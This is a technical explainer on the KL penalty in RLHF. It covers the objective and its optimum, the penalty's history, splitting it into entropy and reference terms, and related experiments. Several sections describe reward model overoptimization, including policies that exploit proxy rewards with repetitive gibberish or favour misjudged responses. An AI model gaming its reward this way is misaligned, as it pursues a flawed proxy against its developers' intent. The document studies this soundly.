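# The KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback: exploration and reward model reliability

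## The KL penalty and the two jobs it was given

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing tokens one after another. People can often say which of two answers is better without being able to state a rule for it. RLHF converts such choices into a numerical reward and trains the model to score higher on it, while a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations still include it.

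### From comparisons to a reward

The pipeline begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the web and books but not to answer requests. Developers first fine-tune it with supervision, which means they collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. By Lambert's count, this step used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

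Pairwise comparisons come next. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 64,000 of them by showing labelers a Reddit post with two candidate summaries and asking which was better. The labels are quite noisy. On one subset, the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

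A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer, which produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

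Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. Two responses with equal scores are predicted to be equally likely to be chosen, while a response that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% predicted chance. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

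The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, which starts as the fine-tuned model, is called the policy, written $\pi$, and is treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. Early work mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO updates the policy on batches of its own responses and clips the objective to remove the incentive to change probabilities by more than a set fraction in one update. The whole pipeline can make up for a large difference in model size. Human evaluators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

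The reward model's score is only a proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality that the score should measure. Stiennon and colleagues noted that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a small set of comparisons over a fairly narrow range of summaries. When they optimized harder against an early version of it, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Overoptimization means training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy does improve at the measured objective, but that objective is a flawed measure of quality.

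### The objective and its solution

The penalty enters as the second term of the training objective:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set, $y$ is a response that the policy produces, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The developer chooses the coefficient $\beta$. The divergence itself is an average log ratio over the policy's own responses:

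$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. At one nat, the policy's responses are, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because the average is taken over what the policy produces, the penalty grows large when the policy favours text that is improbable under the reference model, but text that the policy has stopped producing has little direct effect on it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many points of reward are deducted per nat.

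Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. The probability of a response is a product of token probabilities, which turns the log ratio into a sum:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_t \big[\log \pi(y_t|s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|s_t)\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the response's token at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens before it. The code computes the probability of each token in a sampled response under both models, then subtracts $\beta$ times the log ratio from the reward at that token. The reward model's score is added only once, at the end of the response. InstructGPT used this per-token form, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. If a token has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model, the log ratio is about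 1.1 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.055 points. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model has a negative log ratio, which raises the reward slightly, but the true average of the log ratio is never negative.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form. For a given prompt, the objective rearranges into

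$$J = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimum is $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale.

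The optimal policy stays close to the reference model when $\beta$ is large and concentrates on the highest-scoring responses when $\beta$ is small, though it never produces a response to which the reference model gives zero probability. If two responses' scores differ by 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$, by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, and by about 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. A one-point lead means a preference of only 73% on the Bradley–Terry scale, but at $\beta = 0.05$ it offsets a 20-nat deficit in log-probability under the reference model.

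Real training runs may stop well short of the optimal policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) estimated the optimal policy for a sentiment reward by drawing many samples from the reference model and reweighting them. After two million episodes, there was still a significant gap between the PPO policy and this estimate, and longer training closed most of it. How far a policy moves from the reference model therefore depends on the length of the run as well as on $\beta$.

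*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces DPO, which solves the same formula for $r$ and then fits the policy directly to the comparisons with a cross-entropy loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The KL constraint remains implicit in the loss through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

### Where the penalty came from

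The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent neural networks to write melodies and to generate molecules as strings of characters. They rewarded the networks for following rules of music theory, or for drug-like properties, and penalised KL divergence from a frozen copy trained only on data. They mainly wanted to keep what the networks had learned from the data, because hand-written rewards are incomplete and often "cannot be fully trusted". They called the penalty's entropy term, which measures how spread out a policy's probability is, a "byproduct", but welcomed it because they wanted varied samples. They also noted that a policy that keeps some randomness can explore without added noise.

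Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the idea to chatbots that learn from a fixed log of conversations. Trusting a score too much was more dangerous here because the chatbot could not try out new replies during training. Noisy overestimates of a reply's value therefore went uncorrected, and maximising them drew the policy toward replies with little or no data. The KL penalty was one of their remedies, and they already justified its two halves separately, the reference term by realism and the entropy term by variety.

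Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, then applied the penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, with a reward model trained on human choices. They used the penalty as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. On tasks that required a certain style, it was also part of the task definition, since labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant. A coding error demonstrated this last function. It reversed the sign of the reward while the pull toward natural language stayed in place, and overnight the model learned to write, in readable prose, the kind of text that labelers had instructions to rate lowest.

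They also found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence $d^*$, compared it at each step with the current divergence $d_t$, and let $\beta$ vary:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} \Big[\, 1 + 0.1 \cdot \max\big\{-0.2,\ \min\{0.2,\ d_t/d^* - 1\}\big\} \Big]$$

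$\beta$ rises when the policy has drifted further than the target and falls when it is closer. The bounds of 0.2 on either side limit each adjustment to 2%. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token, a typical probability ratio of 1.5. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* had already described an adaptive penalty that doubled or halved $\beta$ around a target, but it measured distance from the policy just before the update, not from a fixed reference model. Practice has since returned to a small constant $\beta$, according to Lambert in *Lecture 10*, and many recipes that replace the reward model with an automatic checker drop the penalty altogether.

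Stiennon and colleagues kept $\beta$ constant and reduced the reasons for the KL term to two. They wrote that it "acts as an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore", and so deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training".

### Spread and reliability

A policy can satisfy one of these purposes and fail the other. Exploration concerns the policy alone. Reinforcement learning learns only from responses that the policy produces, and if those are nearly identical, there is nothing better or worse to compare. The other purpose is to keep the policy's responses within the reward model's region of competence, the set of responses on which the model's scores are accurate enough to guide training. That region depends on the reward model and the comparisons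 it learned from.

Ziegler and colleagues produced one such failure. They used an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and removed the KL penalty, and the policy settled on strings of repeated, vaguely upbeat words, which the classifier rated as positive with 99.97% probability. When they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, the policy produced slightly more varied gibberish with the same average score. They printed only a handful of samples, but these clearly show that the entropy bonus did not bring the policy back to text that the classifier could score meaningfully.

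The opposite failure is a divergence that looks modest to someone worried about the reward model but comes with a severe loss of variety. Suppose the reference model answers in a certain manner 1% of the time, and the policy comes to answer only in that manner, keeping the reference model's proportions within it. The divergence is then $\log 100$, about 4.6 nats, regardless of response length. That is below the smaller of the two targets that Ziegler and colleagues used. The policy has lost the responses that made up the other 99%, although the reference model also occasionally produces each response that remains.

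The two needs also change for different reasons. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons from the current policy during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Fresh comparisons should widen the range of outputs the reward model can judge reliably and so weaken the case for staying near the reference model, but they cannot restore variety to a policy that has lost it. That range also depends on more than closeness to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Stiennon and colleagues drew their comparisons from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written summaries and various baselines, so the penalty measured distance from only one of the sources that had shaped the reward model.

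A third use, the one that came first in *Sequence Tutor*, is preserving what the model could already do. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of earlier skills closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and the trained model ($R^2 = 0.96$). They averaged the divergence over the original model's responses, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's, so the penalty does not limit that quantity directly. To repair losses on standard language benchmarks, InstructGPT's developers supplemented the penalty with a separate term in the objective, which rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text.

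The KL penalty has a single coefficient, $\beta$, for two jobs, preserving variety for exploration and keeping the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. Raising $\beta$ keeps the policy closer both to responses that the reward model may score accurately and to whatever variety the reference model has. Lowering it loosens both constraints. An adaptive controller can keep the total KL at 6 or 10 nats, but it cannot determine how many of those nats come from lost variety and how many from text that the reward model misjudges. Can one value of $\beta$ serve both exploration and reliability, or does each need its own term?

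## Splitting the penalty into an entropy term and a reference term

The KL penalty already contains two terms, and a line of algebra separates them. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so for any prompt

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy } H(\pi,\,\pi_{\text{ref}})} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[-\log \pi(y|x)\big]}_{\text{entropy } H(\pi)}$$

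Entropy depends only on the policy, not on the reference model. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and $\log n$ for one that chooses evenly among $n$ responses. Cross-entropy to the reference measures how improbable the policy's responses are, on average, under the reference model. KL is cross-entropy minus entropy, so deducting $\beta$ points of reward per nat of KL adds $\beta$ points for each nat of entropy and subtracts $\beta$ points for each nat of cross-entropy.

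Nothing in the algebra requires the two weights to be equal. With $\alpha$ on entropy and $\beta$ on cross-entropy, the objective for a prompt becomes

$$J_{\alpha,\beta}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

### The optimum with two weights

The derivation follows the one for the ordinary penalty. All three terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one:

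$$J_{\alpha,\beta}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) - \alpha\log\pi(y|x)\big] = \alpha\log Z(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. For any positive $\alpha$, the policy can do no better than to match $\pi^*$.

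The separate roles of the weights are easier to see in the log odds of two responses:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y') + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\big)\Big]$$

Inside the brackets, $\beta$ converts log-probability under the reference model into units of reward. A response that is one nat less probable than another under the reference model needs $\beta$ more reward to reach the same total. The entropy weight divides this total, so it affects how much more probable one response is than another under the policy, but not which of the two is more probable.

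Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives the ordinary KL solution. Setting $\beta=0$ removes the reference model and leaves $\pi^*\propto\exp(r/\alpha)$, the solution of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Two responses with the same score are then equally probable, whether or not either is readable. As $\alpha$ grows with $\beta$ fixed, the policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible token strings.

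As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest value of $r + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. At $\alpha=0$, the objective is linear in the policy's probabilities, so always giving that response is optimal (if several tie, they can share the probability in any proportion). Such a policy has no variety, although the reference model still affects which response it gives.

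If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ grow together, the policy returns to the reference model. If $\beta$ grows alone, the exponent $\beta/\alpha$ sharpens the reference distribution until the policy always gives the reference model's single most probable response, regardless of its score. Preserving the reference model's variety therefore requires the entropy term as well as the reference term.

### When the rare response is an error

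Suppose the reference model gives three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 3. C is actually worse than A and B, but its proxy reward is wrong because the reward model was trained on few responses like it. The optimal policies are as follows.

| Entropy weight α | Reference weight β | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
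| (reference model) | | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 56.4% | 36.7% | 6.9% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 | 46.4% | 37.4% | 16.3% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 2 | 70.2% | 29.7% | 0.14% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 59.0% | 38.3% | 2.7% | 0.78 |

Doubling the entropy weight alone more than doubles C's share. It also raises the entropy by 0.14 nats, all from shifting probability to C, since the contribution of the choice between A and B falls slightly. Doubling the reference weight alone nearly eliminates C but makes the ratio of A to B higher than in the reference model. Doubling both returns A and B to the reference model's proportions and leaves C at 2.7%. With no entropy weight, the policy always answers A at $\beta=1$ and always answers C when $\beta$ is below about 0.49.

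The same thing happens with more than three responses. Increasing entropy alone, by setting $\alpha$ above $\beta$, raises the ordinary KL solution to a power below one, which moves probability from responses the policy gives often to those it gives rarely. Those rare responses tend to be rare under the reference model too, and the comparisons used to train the reward model are least likely to include them.

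If C's score of 3 were correct, the same shift would be a discovery, which is the reason for wanting exploration. The entropy term contains no information about whether the score is correct, and choosing the weights carefully does not solve this problem. To make the choice between A and B more even than it is in the reference model, $\alpha$ must exceed $\beta$. When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, C's share cannot fall below 6.7%, however large the two weights are.

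Entropy can also fall without any loss of useful variety. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that this can happen during reinforcement learning simply because the policy gives fewer wrong answers, while the correct ones remain as varied as before. Its remedy is to apply the KL penalty only to correct answers, which did better on mathematics datasets than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. This requires knowing which answers are correct, as one does with verifiable rewards.

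### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proposed the two-weight objective under the name Soft Preference Learning. Their concern was variety and the representation of minority opinions. If a share $p$ of raters prefers response $y$ to $y'$, a reward model that fits these choices perfectly has scores with $e^{r(y)} : e^{r(y')} = p : (1-p)$. Substituting this into the optimum gives

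$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; p^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose raters split 80 to 20 between two responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability. With the ordinary penalty at $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, and gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. With $\alpha=1$, it gives the two responses in the same proportions as the raters, and $\beta$ can stay at 0.1. Slocum and colleagues note that developers typically choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent in practice is between 10 and 100.

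They attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which seems slightly misplaced. At $\beta=1$ the ordinary penalty also gives 80 to 20, and without any penalty the minority response disappears. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term opposes. The problem with a single weight is that it gives 80 to 20 only with a pull towards the reference model ten times stronger than at $\beta=0.1$.

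The example also shows that a formal guarantee against collapse can be weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularised optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty avoids mode collapse. But the theorem allows a minority response to have a probability of 0.0001%, in which case the policy would almost never produce it.

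As with DPO, training does not require a reward model. Solving the optimum for the reward gives $r = \alpha\log\pi^* - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\log Z$, and the last term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\Delta - \beta\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. DPO is the case $\alpha=\beta$, so existing code needs only one coefficient changed.

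The obvious alternative to the entropy weight is raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over the next token as the model writes. This needs no retraining. But temperature acts on each token separately, so a small chance of a nonsense token at every step adds up over a long response. With the entropy weight, $\alpha/\beta$ works at the optimum like a temperature on complete texts, so a text with even one absurd token remains improbable. However, each setting of the weight requires a separate training run.

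Slocum and colleagues compared the two on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained it on comparisons of assistant replies with $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha/\beta$ ranging from 1 to 11, then drew 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried, including some that cut off improbable tokens. Quality still fell as the entropy weight rose, but the text did not become mostly nonsense the way it did at high token temperatures. At the highest settings, the language model that judged variety of content rated the responses as less diverse, a further sign that entropy can increase without adding useful variety.

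They also tested whether variety helps a model solve mathematics problems over many attempts. They trained a different 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, drew 128 solutions per problem, and counted a problem as solved if any of the first $N$ was correct. The results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were as follows.

| GSM8K problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 |
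|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

The extra entropy helped only on hard problems with many attempts, where Soft Preference Learning matched DPO's result at 128 attempts with 84. Elsewhere it lowered accuracy, by ten points on easy problems with one attempt. This came from a very small increase in $\alpha$, from 0.10 to 0.11. At $\alpha/\beta=1.2$, the result for hard problems at 128 attempts fell to 43.1%, below DPO. On the hard part of MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.2 setting did best, with 31.9% against 28.0% for DPO and 30.6% for the best token temperature. The evaluation used 200 problems from each dataset, so a gap of one to four points amounts to at most eight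 problems. When both methods used a sampling rule that discards improbable tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did best on the hard MATH problems.

A third experiment measured calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model's calibration worse. Raising $\alpha/\beta$ quickly reversed this and produced models that were better calibrated than the starting model. Ratios slightly above 1 also gave higher accuracy than DPO.

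Reducing the entropy weight can also help. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same split to make the policy sharper. With $\alpha/\beta$ at 0.9 or 0.95, a Mistral-based model scored higher than with DPO on all four benchmarks they tried, averaged over three seeds. On the coding test HumanEval, the score rose from 28.8% to 30.7% at a ratio of 0.95, a gain well outside the variation between seeds. On GSM8K it rose from 26.4% to 28.8% at 0.9, which is within that variation. A ratio of 1.1 was better only on HumanEval with more than 100 attempts per problem. Together with the results of Slocum and colleagues, this suggests that the right entropy weight depends mostly on how many attempts the user will make, rather than on how reliable the reward is.

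Both studies trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The policy never produced responses for a reward model to score, so it could not find an error like C and be rewarded for repeating it. The results are decent evidence that a separate entropy weight controls variety, but they provide very little evidence about whether raising that weight is safe when a policy trains against a learned reward model.

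### Entropy without a reference

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained against a learned reward model without any reference term. They started from SimPO, a popular relative of DPO that works well on fixed comparisons despite having no reference model. They showed that SimPO's loss follows from the maximum-entropy objective, the case $\beta=0$ above, once one divides log-probabilities by response length and requires the chosen response to win by a fixed margin. SimPO's success suggested that entropy alone might also suffice in reinforcement learning.

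They trained models from the open Pythia series, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used RLOO, which compares the reward of each response with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. One set of runs used the ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Another set replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus and used six coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. Because a policy can increase its entropy by writing more, they divided the bonus by the length of the response. GPT-4o mini then judged the summaries against human-written ones.

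The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate, the size of each training step. At $10^{-6}$, where the KL-penalised runs were stable at every model size, the entropy runs soon overoptimized. At $10^{-7}$, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without an entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized with every entropy coefficient at both $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$, and never beat its starting point. The 6.9-billion-parameter model, like the 1-billion-parameter one, was stable at $10^{-7}$ and overoptimized at $10^{-6}$. Entropy rose in the runs that overoptimized and declined in the stable ones.

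Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the lack of a restoring force, which a small calculation illustrates. Suppose the policy has begun to use an out-of-place token with probability 0.001, while the reference model gives it a probability of one in a million. The log ratio is 6.9 nats, so a KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$ deducts 0.35 points. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's probability. It is also 6.9 nats here, so at the same weight it adds 0.35 points. If the token's probability rises to 0.1, the KL deduction grows to 0.58 points, while the entropy bonus shrinks to 0.12 points but remains positive. The entropy bonus therefore discourages endless repetition, but it pulls the policy towards using all tokens evenly, not towards the language that the reward model learned to score.

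Another experiment reversed the sign of the bonus to reward the policy for low entropy. With the 1-billion-parameter model, this prevented overoptimization even at the higher learning rate, and the best coefficient produced summaries about as good as those from the KL penalty. No coefficient worked with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The entropy bonus therefore probably contributed to the failures at the smaller size, but rewarding low entropy is not a general substitute for a reference model.

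These findings are tentative because each configuration ran with a single random seed, and all the runs used one task and one family of models. Oddly, the middle-sized model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, and Çağatan and Akgün say they cannot separate this from chance variation between runs. The two kinds of regularisation also differed in strength. The entropy term is divided by length, so for a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum in these runs, even the largest entropy coefficient is worth only about 0.009 points per nat, against 0.05 for the KL penalty. Some of the instability may therefore come from weak regularisation rather than from the use of entropy in particular. These limitations less easily explain why none of the six entropy coefficients stabilised the 2.8-billion-parameter model, while the KL penalty kept it stable at ten to twenty times the learning rate.

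The experiment shows that entropy cannot replace the reference term, but it did not test both terms together with different weights, for example $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, in training against a learned reward model. Slocum and colleagues used both terms but had no reward model to exploit, while Çağatan and Akgün used a learned reward model but only one term at a time. The optimum in the three-response example suggests that the combination would be stable but would pick up more of the reward model's errors as $\alpha$ rises, though neither study measured this.

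### The case for equal weights

There is also a principled argument for not splitting the penalty. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the optimal policy under the ordinary penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, which describes which responses are plausible before any feedback, and the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence. Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates the posterior by searching for the closest distribution that a model can represent.

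They begin by observing that plain reward maximisation produces a policy that gives only the highest-scoring response. They consider this wrong even if the reward is perfect, because a language model should represent a range of texts. They concede that one might want only the single best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution still lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that combining many sampled outputs often works better than using the single most probable one.

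If this reading is right, the weights should be equal, because only then does the prior enter with an exponent of one. A reward that is the same for every response contains no evidence, so the optimal policy should equal the reference model, and with equal weights it does. With $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$, the optimum is instead proportional to the square root of the reference probabilities. In the example above, C would go from 1% to 6.7% without any feedback in its favour. Omura and colleagues noted the formal counterpart, which is that the two-weight penalty is not a true divergence because it is not zero when the policy and the reference model are identical.

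The evidence that Korbak and colleagues give for this argument does not favour $\alpha=\beta$ over other positive values of $\alpha$. They point out that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well even without reinforcement learning. But the two-weight objective also minimises a divergence from a target, $\pi^*$, for every positive $\alpha$. Only the claim that the reference model is the right prior favours $\alpha=\beta$, and a developer might reasonably think that the reference model is too narrow or too diffuse.

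The Bayesian reading also does not determine the size of $\beta$. If $\exp(r)$ is the weight of the evidence, then setting $\beta=0.05$ counts the same evidence twenty times. That may be sensible when labels are noisy, as Slocum and colleagues suggest when they liken a low temperature to a majority vote. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on choices such as the value of $\beta$.

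It also matters whether training reaches the posterior. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) analysed the case where a response is either valid or invalid. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the Bayesian posterior, which is the reference model restricted to valid responses, with their relative probabilities intact. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and the choice among imperfect alternatives then depends on how they score on the objective. Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of them valid. One policy is 93% valid and keeps almost the right proportions among the valid responses. Another is 98% valid but gives a single response 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the objective when $\beta$ is below about 0.064, which is within the usual range of values.

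Even a policy that reached the posterior might not be varied enough. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the posterior itself tends to be concentrated when regularisation is weak or all correct answers have equal rewards. For example, if two answers have the same reward and the reference model gives one 99 times the probability of the other, so does the posterior, at any $\beta$. This is correct for someone who trusts the prior but a defect for someone who wants the policy to explore. GX-Chen and colleagues correct it by rescaling the rewards so that every high-reward region receives substantial probability.

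Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who devised RLHF, rejected the premise of Korbak's argument in an online discussion. He thought a model should usually give the output that looks best given the information it has, so a policy with no entropy is often the right end point. A user who wants ten different answers should build that variety into the reward, for instance by rewarding a solution that works given that earlier attempts have failed. He saw staying close to the distribution of web text as a shortcut for this rather than a principle. He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

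Several results above support Christiano where the goal is one good answer. Omura and colleagues improved benchmark scores by weighting entropy slightly less than the reference term, and Slocum and colleagues lost ten points on easy problems by weighting it slightly more. He is also right that an ordinary reward cannot favor variety. If each response has a fixed score, the expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities, so at least one of the best policies always gives the same response. A reward for variety has to depend on the other samples or on the policy itself, as an entropy bonus does. It is less clear whether anyone can write a reward that captures useful variety better than entropy does, and Christiano granted that this would be difficult in the short run.

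His end point also assumes that the reward deserves to be maximised. In the three-response example, a policy with no entropy and a small $\beta$ always gives the wrong response. Another participant in the discussion objected that if people never learn to give accurate feedback on difficult questions, staying near existing text remains an important protection against optimising for bad feedback. A further reply was that the reward model's task is easier if the model has to be accurate only on text that resembles what people write.

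Christiano's reasons for keeping the penalty concern the course of training, while Korbak and colleagues were describing the distribution that training should end with. A developer could accept both views by keeping $\alpha$ high while the policy is still learning and lowering it later. Neither view gives a reason to drop the reference term while the reward model is fallible. In both, the protection from that term depends on the empirical assumption that the responses the reward model gets wrong are those to which the reference model assigns low probability.

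## How well KL distance tracks reward model error

To test whether the reward model's errors are concentrated in responses that the reference model would rarely give, researchers have to compare proxy reward with true reward at many distances from the reference model. This would take too many human labels to be practical, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model in place of the humans.

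### A gold reward model in place of people

Their "gold" reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and they defined the true reward as its score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that the initial policy averages zero and one unit is one standard deviation of gold reward.

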